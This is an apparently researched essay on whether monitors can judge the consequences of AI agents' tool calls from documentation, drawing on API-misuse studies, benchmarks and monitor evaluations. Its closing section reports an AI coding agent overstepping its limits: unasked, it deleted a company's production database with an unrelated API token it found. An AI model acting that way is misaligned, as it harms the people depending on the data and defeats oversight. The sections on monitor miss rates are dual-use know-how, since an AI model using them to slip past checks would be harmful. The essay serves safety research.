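Even when the documentation is complete and correct, a call can do damage because the caller uses the operation wrongly. Software engineers call this API misuse, meaning a call that breaks a rule for using an operation correctly, whether or not the rule is written down. Research on API misuse is a good test of a simple proposal for monitors, which is to stop every call that breaks a documented rule. The proposal works only if the calls that break documented rules are the same calls that do harm.

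Callers do break documented rules. Java programmers often go through a collection of items with an iterator, an object that returns the items one at a time. Java's documentation thoroughly explains that the iterator stops working if the program changes the collection while the iterator is in use. *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors* (Amann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of the top 5% of 2,854 Stack Overflow threads about the resulting error. In 57% of the reviewed threads, the poster asked how to fix this mistake. A monitor with the documentation could catch it, but a call can also do harm while following every written rule, or break a rule without any effect.

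### Kinds of misuse

Amann and colleagues built a classification from MUBench, a collection of API misuses in Java. The first 90 came from a survey of developers and more than 1,200 bug reports, and the researchers wrote ten more to illustrate rules from earlier studies. The most common fault was a missing check (48 cases), followed by a missing call (30), a redundant call (13) and missing error handling (10). The classification records only whether something is missing or redundant, so it has no separate category for a wrong order or a wrong argument.

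Most of the MUBench cases make a program crash or return a wrong answer. The same kinds of mistake can also change things outside the program, as these invented examples show:

| Kind of misuse | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Missing call | A script writes a backup but never saves the last part to disk, so the backup is incomplete |
| Wrong order | A script deletes the old copy of a database before the new copy is ready |
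| Missing check | A script empties a folder without checking that the folder's name isn't blank, and starts deleting from the top of the disk |
| Wrong argument | An agent gives an amount in cents to a tool that expects dollars, and a $20 refund becomes $2,000 |
| Ignored error | A bank rejects a transfer, but the script marks the invoice as paid |
| Repeated call | A payment request times out after the charge has gone through, the agent sends it again, and the customer pays twice |

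The repeated call is what Amann and colleagues call redundant iteration, where a program repeats a step that must not run more than once. It is hard for a monitor to catch because each request is correct on its own and the tool's description may be accurate. Anthropic's monitor doesn't receive tool outputs, so it would see two identical charge requests but not the time-out between them. Even if a monitor did see the time-out, that wouldn't show whether the first charge had gone through.

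### Unusual calls and wrong calls

Many automatic misuse detectors derive their rules from existing code instead of using written ones. They search for calls that often appear together, treat these patterns as correct and report any departure from them. Amann and colleagues tested four such detectors on Java projects. They reviewed each detector's top findings on five projects, up to 20 per project, and confirmed 17 of the 230 findings as misuses. They confirmed 5 of the most precise detector's 44 findings (11.4%).

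The detectors also missed most of the known misuses. The best of them found 11 of 53 (20.8%) when it had to learn usage patterns from the project it was checking. In a separate test, the researchers supplied 50 copies of a correct example for each misuse, and a different detector did best, finding 31 of 64 (48.4%). It had found none of the 53 in the first test, so it could recognise many misuses but had lacked examples of correct use.

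About a third of the false alarms concerned code that was merely uncommon. For example, two detectors had learned that programs that read the key of a table entry usually also read its value, so they flagged programs that read only one. A monitor that relies on its memory of how people normally call an API could make the same mistake. It could also miss a harmful call that is common.

False alarms cause another problem if a person has to deal with them. *Active Learning of Discriminative Subgraph Patterns for API Misuse Detection* (2022), which tests a later detector on an extended version of MUBench, cites three studies showing that developers rarely use tools with many false positives. Claude Code's users approve nearly all the prompts they see, possibly because they have also seen many false alarms.

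### Harmful calls that break no written rule

Cryptography has many rules that a programmer can break without noticing, because the program still runs and its output still looks scrambled. Egele, Brumley and colleagues checked apps against six such rules, including not to use a constant as the secret key, in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (2013). Their tool traced where the values passed to each cryptographic function came from in the app's code, to see, for example, whether a key was written into the app. Of 11,748 apps that used cryptography, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one rule.

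The documentation was partly responsible. CBC, a common way of encrypting data, needs a random starting value. Without one, the encryption can reveal when two messages begin the same way. Egele and colleagues found that the documentation for CBC did not warn against using a constant. The defaults were also unsafe. A programmer who asked for AES, a strong cipher, without naming a mode got ECB, which encrypts identical blocks of text identically. A monitor that compared these calls with the reference pages could have approved them.

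The 88% does not mean that attackers could break into 88% of the apps. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) point out in *To Fix or Not to Fix* that earlier studies reported misuse in 87% to 96% of such apps without examining whether the findings were valid or how severe they were. Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* describes another study, in which researchers took apart 28 apps by hand to see whether attackers could exploit the misuses their tool had reported. Attackers could do so in 14 of the apps, though some attacks would first require extra privileges on the phone.

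Missing rules are only part of why programmers struggle with these APIs. *Jumping Through Hoops*, by Nadi, Krüger and colleagues, combines four studies: an analysis of the 100 most viewed Stack Overflow questions on Java cryptography, another of 100 GitHub projects, and two surveys with 48 developers in total. Of the 93 questions that were really about cryptography, 53 (57%) came from people who knew something about the subject but couldn't work out how to use the API. Another 14 came from people who lacked that knowledge, such as one who wanted to decrypt a hash, which is impossible by design.

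One of the 53 called a method that encrypts part of the data and returns the result, but ignored what it returned. Any later decryption would be wrong, and someone who had already deleted the original file would have lost data. In the smaller survey, ten of the eleven developers had spent hours reading and trying solutions before asking for help. Of the six who described their obstacles in their own words, five named documentation.

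### Broken rules that do no harm

The best evidence on documented rules comes from Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues' *How Good are the Specs?* (2016). They used 182 formal rules that earlier researchers had derived from sentences in Java's documentation containing wording such as "must", "should" or "it is better to". They ran the tests of 200 open-source projects while a tool called JavaMOP monitored method calls and reported each one that broke a rule. They then inspected 652 violations by hand and sent the apparent bugs to the projects' developers, with a proposed fix for each.

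The researchers could not classify 12 of the 652 violations. Of the other 640, 530 (83%) were false alarms and 110 appeared to be real bugs. Only 11 of the 182 rules revealed any bugs. The false alarm rate would have been higher if the researchers had not excluded violations of 21 rules that were broken, could not reveal a bug or always gave false alarms.

One rule requires a program to check that an iterator has items left before taking the next one. It accounted for 157 violations, 150 of them false alarms. A program that has just checked that a list isn't empty can safely take the first item without checking the iterator, but doing so breaks the rule. Another rule required a lock on data that several parts of a program might use at once. A developer of the XStream library rejected the proposed lock because the code ran only during setup, when XStream's documentation already warned against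 such shared use. The code did violate the rule, but recognizing that the violation was harmless required knowledge of the whole program.

Some false alarms were harmless breaches of the documentation, but in others the call was correct and the formal rule left out a condition or got one wrong. For example, one rule requires a program to flush an output stream (send on any data still waiting in it) before reading the result, but it did not recognise some calls that flush the stream. The 83% therefore includes both harmless violations and errors in translating English into formal rules. A monitor that reads the English directly might avoid some of those errors but make others.

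Violations of strictly worded rules were not consistently more likely to be real bugs. *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, a later version of the study by Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, compared false alarm rates by the severity that the rules' writers had assigned from the text. The rate was 91% for rules graded "error" and 77% for rules graded "warning". In a repeat of the experiment on 18 larger projects, the order was reversed, with 80% for "error" and 88% for "warning". The overall rate was again about 86%.

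A monitor that stopped exactly the calls that broke documented rules would approve harmful calls that broke unwritten ones, such as calls that use the constant starting value. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of Java documentation with code suggests that many rules are unwritten. If the monitor's alarms were no more accurate than those in the Java experiment, it would also stop about five harmless calls for each one that revealed a real problem.

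Ignoring the documented rules would also be a mistake. Developers eventually accepted 76 of the 95 bugs that Legunsen and colleagues reported, including dozens where a program might read incomplete data because it had not flushed a stream. Three rules had relatively low false alarm rates in both experiments, so a monitor could give more weight to rules with a good record. When a call violates any other rule, the monitor should check what the call would change rather than block it outright.

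### Misuse by language models

Language models make many of the same mistakes as people when they use APIs, as well as some different ones. Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, had three code-completion models fill in method names and arguments in real Python and Java programs, and annotated 6,701 misuses. Some calls lacked a required item or had an unnecessary one. Others used a method or argument that the model had invented. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) also reports both familiar human mistakes and invented APIs.

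An invented method normally fails as soon as the program runs. Zhuo and colleagues' fourth category, intent misuse, is more worrying for a monitor because the call is valid but does the wrong thing for the task. In their example, a program needed the length of a vector, but the model chose a function that makes each component positive. Similarly, an agent asked to take someone off a project team might call `remove_user`, which deletes the person's whole account. The call would follow its documentation, so the monitor would have to compare the call's effect with the request to catch the mistake.

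Models also use outdated APIs. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models used deprecated calls, which a library's developers advise against or plan to remove, at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. Telling a model which version it is working with may not prevent this. In *LibEvoBench* (2026), most models effectively ignored library versions, and naming the version in the prompt did not measurably improve results. The models had no tools in this test, which put them in a similar position to a monitor that judges a call from memory. However, the test measured how models write code, not how they judge it.

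### Whether documentation reduced misuse

Some earlier work found that giving models documentation for the right library version helped them complete code. But *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) notes that the benchmarks mostly did not check whether the code ran correctly. Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes to Python libraries, tested 11 models on them, and ran the code the models wrote. All the changes were made after December 2023, and the models' training data was older. Every prompt included a short description of the change, and some also included the full documentation.

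The documentation raised the share of programs that at least tried to use the updated API from 75% to 93%. Among those programs, the share that ran rose from 43% to 66%. Models had the most trouble with existing functions whose names, arguments or results had changed, where only 58% of programs ran even with the documentation. The researchers suggest that models keep using the old form when most of it still looks right. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the share that ran by another 11 percentage points, mostly because of the check. All 11 models are now old, so the size of the gain is a better guide to how current models behave than the failure rates are.

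*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, alongside the older Llama 3.3. The models wrote 23,760 programs for 12 Java security tasks, with different material added to the prompt. The researchers looked for misuse with an automatic tool and reviewed by hand every program that compiled and used the required API.

| Material added to the task | Valid GPT-5.5 programs with misuse | Valid Llama 3.3 programs with misuse |
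|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| A short instruction to write secure code | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| API reference | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| Official developer guides | 14.0% | 39.4% |
| Code examples | 10.5% | 21.4% |
| Descriptions of known misuses | 0% | 29.5% |

Every kind of material reduced observed misuse, but the API reference helped less than guides, examples or warnings. The warnings described the same misuses that the researchers then looked for, which makes the 0% less impressive. With only 12 tasks, the differences between kinds of material are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a tool's author may prevent more misuse with one explicit warning, such as "do not repeat this call after a time-out", than with a complete list of arguments.

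For GPT-5.5, the short instruction reduced misuse more than the API reference did, although it contained no facts about the API. The model must already have known how to avoid some of the mistakes. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) reports a similar result. Its method raised the rate of secure choices by 5 to 15 percentage points by adjusting a model's internal activity while the model writes code, without adding any text to the prompt. So some misuse happens because a model doesn't apply what it knows, and better documentation may do little to reduce it.

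### Bugs in programs and actions by agents

Most of this research concerns bugs in programs, whereas a monitor judges one action at a time. A program has to work for every input, so a missing check counts as a bug even if the input that would trigger it never arrives. An agent's call runs once, with arguments that the monitor can read. If the folder name in the call isn't blank, the missing check for a blank one doesn't matter. Many misuses also just cause a crash, and the agent can then read the error message and try again.

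This is a good reason not to apply the published rates to agents. None of these studies measured how often an agent's tool calls break a rule, or how often harm follows when they do. But seeing the actual call does not eliminate false alarms, because JavaMOP checked real calls with real values and most of its alarms were still false. Immediate harm was probably even rarer than true alarms. The projects' own tests all passed during the 2016 experiment, so the 92 apparent bugs found while running them caused no failure that the tests could detect.

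The kinds of API misuse apply to agents more directly than the rates of misuse do. Agents often act by writing and running a script, and a script that loops over 10,000 customer records may well reach a blank field that it doesn't check for. A series of tool calls can also go wrong in the same ways as a program, such as by running steps in the wrong order, ignoring an error or repeating a step. Programmers normally try new payment code on a test account first, but an agent that repeats a payment request may be charging a real customer's card.

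## How well models predict consequences from text

A monitor has to estimate what a call will do before anyone sees the result. Researchers have tested how well models do this from app screens, tool descriptions, shell commands and records of an agent's session. The models' scores vary widely, partly because researchers determined the correct answers in different ways. In many tests, the correct answer came from a person or model that had read the same text as the model under test, so those tests miss any effect the text leaves out.

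### Judging impact from a screen

Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, directly tested how well models judge the impact of an action. They had 15 people use common iPhone apps through a web browser and record actions they would be uncomfortable leaving to an AI agent, such as sending a message or changing account details. This produced 209 complete recordings. Annotators looked at the screens and a short description of each action, then rated its impact at one of three levels. An action had minimal impact if they would let an agent do it without asking, moderate if they would want to confirm it first, and significant if they would insist on doing it themselves. Five models received the same material and question.

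A version of GPT-4 that could process the screenshots did best. It matched the annotators' ratings on 58.4% of the actions when the prompt included a list of kinds of impact, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step, but on only 25.8% when the prompt was just the question. However, the annotators had rated 49.3% of the actions as moderate, so a program that always answered "moderate" would have done at least as well as 14 of the 20 combinations of model and prompt.

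The models often overestimated impact. GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's empty history as significant, perhaps because it associated deletion with danger even when there was nothing to delete. A monitor with this bias would interrupt people unnecessarily.

The models also had trouble judging whether an action could be undone, with a top score of 67%. People found this hard too. The first two annotators agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time, but agreed on the overall impact level 95% of the time.

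Zhang and colleagues excluded hidden effects, such as changes to what an app later recommends, so the weather tool's profile update would not have counted as an impact. They also omitted two of their ten categories from the evaluation, how long an effect lasts and whether the user can verify that the action worked, because the recordings had too little variety in them. In their example, someone turns off a garden watering system by phone and learns from the water bill that it kept running. A screen is least informative about what they left out, so the test covered the easier part of the problem.

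All five models are old, and current ones would probably score higher, but the scores would still measure only agreement with people who had looked at the same screens.

### Labels from another reader of the same text

A label is the answer that a test treats as correct. Human annotators are a sensible source of labels for whether a user would want to confirm an action, but a poor source for what the action will change if they know only what the monitor knows. If the annotators and the monitor read the same incomplete description and miss the same effect, the test counts the monitor's wrong answer as correct.

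Suppose that 100 of 1,000 calls cause harm. In 60 of them, the tool's description makes the harm evident, and in the other 40, only the code shows it. A monitor stops 54 of the 60 and none of the 40. Annotators who read only the descriptions label 60 calls as harmful, so the monitor appears to catch 90% of harmful calls. If researchers instead ran every call and recorded the damage, they would find that it catches 54%.

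Labels based on the text would also penalise a better monitor. Suppose a second monitor treats terse descriptions as a warning sign and also stops 20 of the 40 calls with hidden harm. The annotators labelled those calls harmless, so the test counts them as false alarms. A company that chose or trained its monitor on these labels would favour monitors that treat unmentioned effects as absent.

Labels from execution avoid this problem to the extent that someone records the relevant effects. A test that runs the weather tool and checks only the forecast would still miss the profile update. People can also produce independent labels by reading the code, as Shi and colleagues did when they checked tool descriptions by hand.

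### Tools simulated by a model

Testing agents on real bank accounts would be dangerous, so ToolEmu, a test framework from 2023, uses a model to simulate the tools. When the agent calls a tool, the simulating model reads the tool's specification and writes a plausible result. Another model then grades the session for safety. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolEmu's 144 test cases, which cover 36 sets of tools for tasks such as banking, managing health records and controlling door locks. The user's instructions are harmless but leave out something important, and the simulator sets up situations in which a careless guess is likely to go wrong.

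A simulator of this kind inherits the specification's omissions. Given the weather tool's specification, it would return a forecast for New York. Nothing in the specification would lead it to update a user profile, so the grader would see no such change. The simulator could invent an extra effect based on general knowledge of weather tools, but that would be a guess and might not match this tool. ToolEmu is useful for studying how agents handle vague instructions when the test's author already knows the danger, but it can't reveal what a real tool does beyond its specification.

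Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, used ToolEmu to compare what models know about risks with what they notice. They collected 328 simulated sessions that contained a risky action. A model selected the candidates from a larger set, and people filtered them. The researchers then tested nine models on the same sessions in three ways:

| What the model received | What counted as a pass | Pass rate |
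|---|---|---|
| A short summary of the situation and the action | Calling the action risky | Over 98% |
| The full record of the session | Calling the session risky | 60.3% to 88.4% |
| The session up to the risky action, with the model as the agent | Continuing safely | 4.8% to 25.6% |

One summary described a user who needs space on a nearly full disk and an agent that deletes files without verifying their importance. A monitor given this summary has much less to do, because the summary identifies the deletion and mentions the missing check. In the full record, the model has to notice both among the other calls and results.

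Every session in the test was risky, so a model that always answered "risky" would have scored 100% on the first two tasks. The results therefore don't measure how often models raise false alarms. The labels also came from readers of the same simulated records. The drop between the first two rows is still informative because the underlying cases were the same.

Tang and colleagues then applied this finding by adding one model that rewrote the session as a short general summary and another that then reviewed each proposed action. Across eight agents, the average rate of safe behaviour, as graded by a model, rose from 14% to 69%. A monitor might benefit from a similar step, though a summary can highlight an effect only if the record contains some sign of it.

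*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far a simulation can drift from reality. The researchers compared a simulator that worked from a description of an environment with one that also used records of earlier sessions. An agent played two text games inside each simulator, one set in a household (ALFWorld) and one in a science laboratory (SciWorld). The researchers then replayed the agent's commands in the real games.

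| Game | Basis of the simulation | Tasks solved in the simulation | Tasks solved when replayed in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Description | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Recorded sessions | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld | Description | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld | Recorded sessions | 87.5% | 60% |

In one household task, the agent tried to place a tissue box with a "put" command, which the game does not support. The simulator that had only a description reported success and continued as if the box were in place. The other simulator correctly predicted that nothing would happen, and the agent then found the valid command, "move". A monitor that predicts an action's result before approving it could make the same kind of mistake, and a coherent account of what follows is not evidence that the first step was predicted correctly.

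The gain was smaller when the task was to predict the next output of a computer terminal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.8 out of 100 from a description and 65.4 with the full system, as graded by a model that compared its predictions with the real output. Adding recorded examples to a bare list of actions and state variables improved the predictions. Rules and notes derived from the recordings did not help on their own. This suggests that a few real runs of a tool may be more useful to a monitor than a longer general description.

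Recorded sessions can also be incomplete, because they contain what the tool returned, which may not include everything it changed. Long and colleagues deal with part of this problem by tracking changes that produce no output. If an agent deletes a file and the terminal prints nothing, the simulator should still report a missing file when the agent later tries to open it. The simulator also treats anything missing from its record of the current state as unknown instead of false, which is Reiter's open-world assumption. But the weather tool's profile update might never affect a later forecast, so thousands of recorded calls might not reveal it.

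### Missing and wrong documentation

Removing tool documentation lowers agents' task completion rate only slightly. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 212 tasks that required outside tools, with four levels of documentation. The average completion rate was 60.0% with full documentation, 58.0% without descriptions of what the tools do, 56.1% without descriptions of the arguments, and 55.1% with neither. GPT-4o's rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points when both were missing. Xiong, Wang and colleagues suggest that such models can work out what a tool does from its name and the names of its arguments.

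This result is encouraging for task completion, but not for monitoring. A developer who leaves out half of a tool's documentation may never notice, because agents will keep using the tool successfully. The test counted completed tasks, so a tool that did its job but also changed something else would have received full credit. GPT-4 wrote the "full" documentation, which may also omit effects that GPT-4 had no way to learn about.

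*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) found a similarly small benefit when models write code. Descriptions attached to the code significantly helped only two of seven models, and those gains were negligible.

Wrong documentation can harm a model's predictions more than missing documentation. In *Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding*, Macke and Doyle (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write tests stating what each of 164 short Python functions would return for particular inputs, then ran the tests. With no comments in the code, 44.7% of GPT-3.5's tests and 78.5% of GPT-4's passed. Correct comments made no significant difference. Comments taken from an unrelated function reduced the pass rates to 22.1% and 68.1%.

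Wrong comments did more harm than missing ones, at least for these two models. Missing comments did little harm because the models could read the code, which made correct comments largely redundant. That finding doesn't apply to a monitor that has only a tool description, because it has no other source for what the description leaves out.

The wrong comments were also easy to recognise, since they described a different function. By contrast, the false description of the trading tool, which says the tool asks the user before sending an order, fits the tool's name and purpose. Newer models may be better at ignoring an obviously misplaced comment but still rely on a plausible one. The more recent hand check by Shi and colleagues supports this concern, since a model that could see the code found only 47% of real mismatches when asked to confirm that the description was right.

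Better documentation seems to matter more when the task is to predict what code will do. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) presents a method for generating accurate and complete documentation of a piece of code. Models predicted a function's output 12.8% to 24.5% more accurately from this documentation than from text written by people or by a simpler automatic method. The result suggests that a description can be good enough for using a tool but not detailed enough for predicting its behaviour, although the models were predicting outputs rather than side effects.

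None of these experiments directly tests whether a monitor treats an omission as the absence of an effect. Xiong and colleagues removed whole descriptions. Macke and Doyle also removed lines of comments at random, but their results did not settle whether partial comments hurt a model's understanding. Neither team deliberately removed only the sentence about a side effect from an otherwise convincing description, which is the most important case here.

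### Monitors that judge actions before they run

Several recent systems do the monitor's job. CARE, a checker for shell commands by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), checks one command at a time, using the command and the facts needed to work out which files it refers to. It has no access to the user's request or the rest of the session. Fixed rules score the command for what it does, where it acts and whether it resembles a known dangerous pattern. Only unclear cases go to a model, and in the main test these were 23 of the 549 commands.

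CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands and blocked 3 of the 329 safe ones. A model that judged every command by itself caught 148 dangerous commands and blocked 37 safe ones. It was a fairly small open model, and a leading one might have done better.

Much of CARE's success came from stored knowledge. Without its list of what commands do, the rules alone caught 42% of the dangerous commands instead of 76%. Without the analysis of file locations, they caught 53%. This approach suits the shell because the same few hundred programs appear on millions of machines, and a small team can describe the important ones, but somebody would have to write a similar list for each private tool.

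For this test, the researchers labeled a command dangerous if it came from a set of known attacks and safe if it came from a set of everyday commands, apart from a few commands they added by hand. An everyday command that would erase valuable files if run in the wrong folder would therefore count as safe.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues had a model generate 600 commands from requests for harmful actions and ran each one in a sandbox. With only its fixed rules switched on, CARE let through 224 commands (37%) that then ran successfully. The test measured whether an allowed command worked, but not what else it changed. The sandbox also blocked connections to outside machines, so a command that needed one would probably have failed there and counted as harmless.

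DreamGuard, by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), takes as input the user's task, the session so far including tool outputs, and the proposed action. A small neural network keeps a running numerical summary of the session. It predicts a similar summary for the state after the action and estimates the risk from that prediction, in about 25 milliseconds. On unseen sessions from the benchmark that supplied its training data, it flagged 96.3% of the unsafe sessions and 3.7% of the safe ones. On three other benchmarks, it flagged 74% to 77% of the unsafe sessions, but also 10% to 29% of the safe ones.

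Prediction seems to help. Removing DreamGuard's step for predicting the next state raised false alarms on one benchmark from 9.8% to 25.4%. But DreamGuard learned to predict what the agent would observe next, and an agent that calls the weather tool observes a forecast whether or not its profile has changed. A model drafted the labels that mark individual steps as hazardous, and two people reviewed them without running the actions to see what happened.

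Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The 52 real cases of overreach used to test it probably have better labels than most, because the people who refused or flagged those actions may have known things about their systems that were not in the transcript. But the sample is small. The monitor missed 17% of the actions, or about nine, so the finding that it had identified the danger in most of those could be based on as few as five cases.

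This monitor performed worse on the test of overreach when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the outputs of its tools to the monitor's input. Information about the system's actual state worked better. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the monitor with artificial harmful actions, Anthropic responded mainly by adding information about the environment to its input, such as whether a repository is public. On a separate set of cases that Anthropic had never seen, the monitor then caught about half of those it had previously missed.

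Anthropic also compared sessions where the monitor approved actions with sessions where people did. Its safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions. A model graded each one for harm from 0 to 10. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the sessions with monitor approval and 6.3% of those with human approval. An unnoticed side effect would probably not have led to a flag, so neither percentage would include it.

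BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account, reports a much less favourable result. It describes a test with 128 ambiguous requests for tasks such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. The system let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%). The published rates imply that the monitor never reviewed 51 of those 115, because Claude Code's fixed rules had already allowed them. The monitor missed 64 of the 91 dangerous actions it did review (70%).

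Another Claude model supplied these labels, with some human checks. The scenarios also varied in how specific the user's request was, so many of the errors may be about whether the action was permitted more than about its impact. The gap between 17% and 70% is too large to be chance and probably reflects the choice of cases. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the monitor would miss an undocumented effect.

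### What models know beyond the documentation

For common software, current models are trained on far more than the official documentation, including source code, bug reports and posts by people who lost files. These other sources can make up for errors in the documentation. For example, a model trained on the user's warning about acid-state's Archive folder could predict that deleting the folder is dangerous, even though the library's documentation called it safe.

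This objection is largely right for common commands. A capable model can predict without a manual page that `git reset --hard` will discard uncommitted work, and this is consistent with Anthropic's finding that its monitor usually recognised the danger in the actions it missed. Models can also fill some gaps from what is typical. If a weather service's description doesn't mention a query log, a model might still allow for one because many such services keep them.

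General knowledge stops helping when nothing in the input distinguishes two tools. Two weather tools might have the same name, description and arguments, even though one only looks up a forecast and the other also updates the user's profile. A monitor given only this text receives identical input for both, so however capable it is, it has no basis for rating one as riskier. To tell them apart, it needs input that connects a tool to facts it has learned, such as the name of a well-known public server.

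A model can't learn from public code or forum posts exactly what a company's private tool does. Suppose a company has an internal tool called `archive_customer`. At most companies, a tool with that name would probably hide a record from the main list, so a model would reasonably expect the same here. If this company's version also cancels the customer's subscription, the model would miss that, and its knowledge of similar tools would make it more confident in the wrong prediction.

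New versions cause a similar problem. When the weather tool gains analytics but keeps its name, a model trained before the change has learned only about the tool without them. Giving the version number may not help if the model's training data didn't cover that version. Models may also fail to use relevant knowledge they have. Most models tested in *LibEvoBench* effectively ignored which version they were asked about.

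Even a model trained on the results of millions of real commands would have to learn a particular system's settings from another source. A `git push` might only store code in one project but publish a website in another, depending on rules that somebody set up on the server. Long and colleagues build this distinction between general behavior and local conditions into their simulator. It can learn from a recorded session how a terminal displays a file, but not whether that file exists in the current session.

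It is also uncertain how far stronger models will close the gap between knowing about a risk and noticing it. Among the nine models Tang and colleagues tested, which date from 2023 to 2025, the more capable ones had a slightly smaller gap, but the trend was weak. The current monitor in Claude Code blocked 89% of the plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so models can now do well when the danger is in the text.

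A strong model could still help with an unfamiliar tool by recognising that it doesn't know enough. Bonagiri and colleagues tested something close to this in ToolEmu. One prompt told agents they could quit at any time, and a stricter one told them they must quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or lacked the knowledge to judge them. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34% of tasks when told it could and 72% under the stricter prompt. Its safety score was 1.0 out of 3 when the prompt didn't mention quitting and 2.2 under the stricter prompt, while its helpfulness score hardly changed. GPT-5 quit only 12% of tasks under the stricter prompt, but it started with a higher safety score. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under that prompt.

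Some models can therefore treat missing information as a reason for caution when told to. But every ToolEmu case has a danger built in, so quitting is often the right choice, and the experiment doesn't measure how many harmless tasks the same instruction would stop. A monitor that followed the instruction literally could hardly approve any call to a tool with a one-line description, because such a description almost never rules out negative consequences.

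## Effects that depend on the system an action runs in

Even if a tool's documentation described every effect and rule, a monitor couldn't work out a call's impact from it alone, because the impact also depends on where the call runs. For example, suppose a command deletes a folder called `data`. The folder may be empty on one machine and hold a company's only customer records on another. The command may work only from an administrator's account. If the storage keeps old versions, the user can restore the folder the next day. If another team's billing program reads from the folder every night, the deletion will also stop the invoices.

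Documentation could cover all of this with conditions, such as "if versioning is on, the files remain recoverable", but the monitor would still need to know which conditions hold. A reference page written for all of a company's customers can't record what one customer's folder contains today.

The size of this problem varies by operation. Good documentation is enough to judge the impact of a call that returns the current time, since that impact is much the same everywhere, but the impact of a deletion depends almost entirely on what is there to delete.

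### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. An AI agent deleted the company's live database on Friday 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

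The agent was part of Cursor, an AI coding tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, it found credentials that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The deletion required an API token, a secret string that lets a program act on an account, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.

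The agent sent one web request containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and a volume ID beginning with `3d2c42fb`. Railway's API carried out the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Railway's backups of it appeared to be gone too.

The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers had no accounts in the restored database, although the payment processor was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

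Railway recovered the data within days. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for the company, explains that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" even for customers who have not set up their own. The request had also triggered a cascading deletion that made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems. For a while PocketOS seemed to have lost three months of records, but it ended up losing several days of normal business.

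When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also wrote that it hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume and hadn't read Railway's documentation. Its account is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it matches what happened. Live Science similarly warns against reading the statement as a confession.

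### What Railway's documentation covered

Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* has one sentence on what deleting a volume does: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." The sentence doesn't mention environments or backups, even though the same page lists the calls for creating and restoring backups. The page also describes a "volume instance" as a volume in a specific environment. A careful reader might have suspected from this that one volume could serve several environments, and that a deletion request that didn't specify an environment could affect more than staging.

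The information about backups is on another page, Railway's *Backups*, where the second of three caveats at the bottom reads "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane quoted this line soon after the deletion and called it buried. The line is also ambiguous, because Railway treats wiping and deleting as different operations. According to a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026) in the Railway forum thread *Production Data Loss*, a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period and a wiped one has none. Someone who knew that distinction could have concluded that the caveat didn't cover deletion.

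In an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab told customers that they had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. But `volumeDelete` skipped this grace period when a program called it through the API. Railway's *Public API* describes the API as the same one that powers the dashboard, so a reader could reasonably have expected the same protection from both. The earlier post's only hint of the difference is in a code sample and its explanation, where deletion is immediate if the request lacks a delay flag or certain other fields.

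Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a person lost data through the same call, `volumeDelete`. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reports having two volumes attached to one database service and deleting the one with the live data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window in the company's documentation applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway staff therefore knew about the difference, but the page on deleting volumes through the API didn't mention it.

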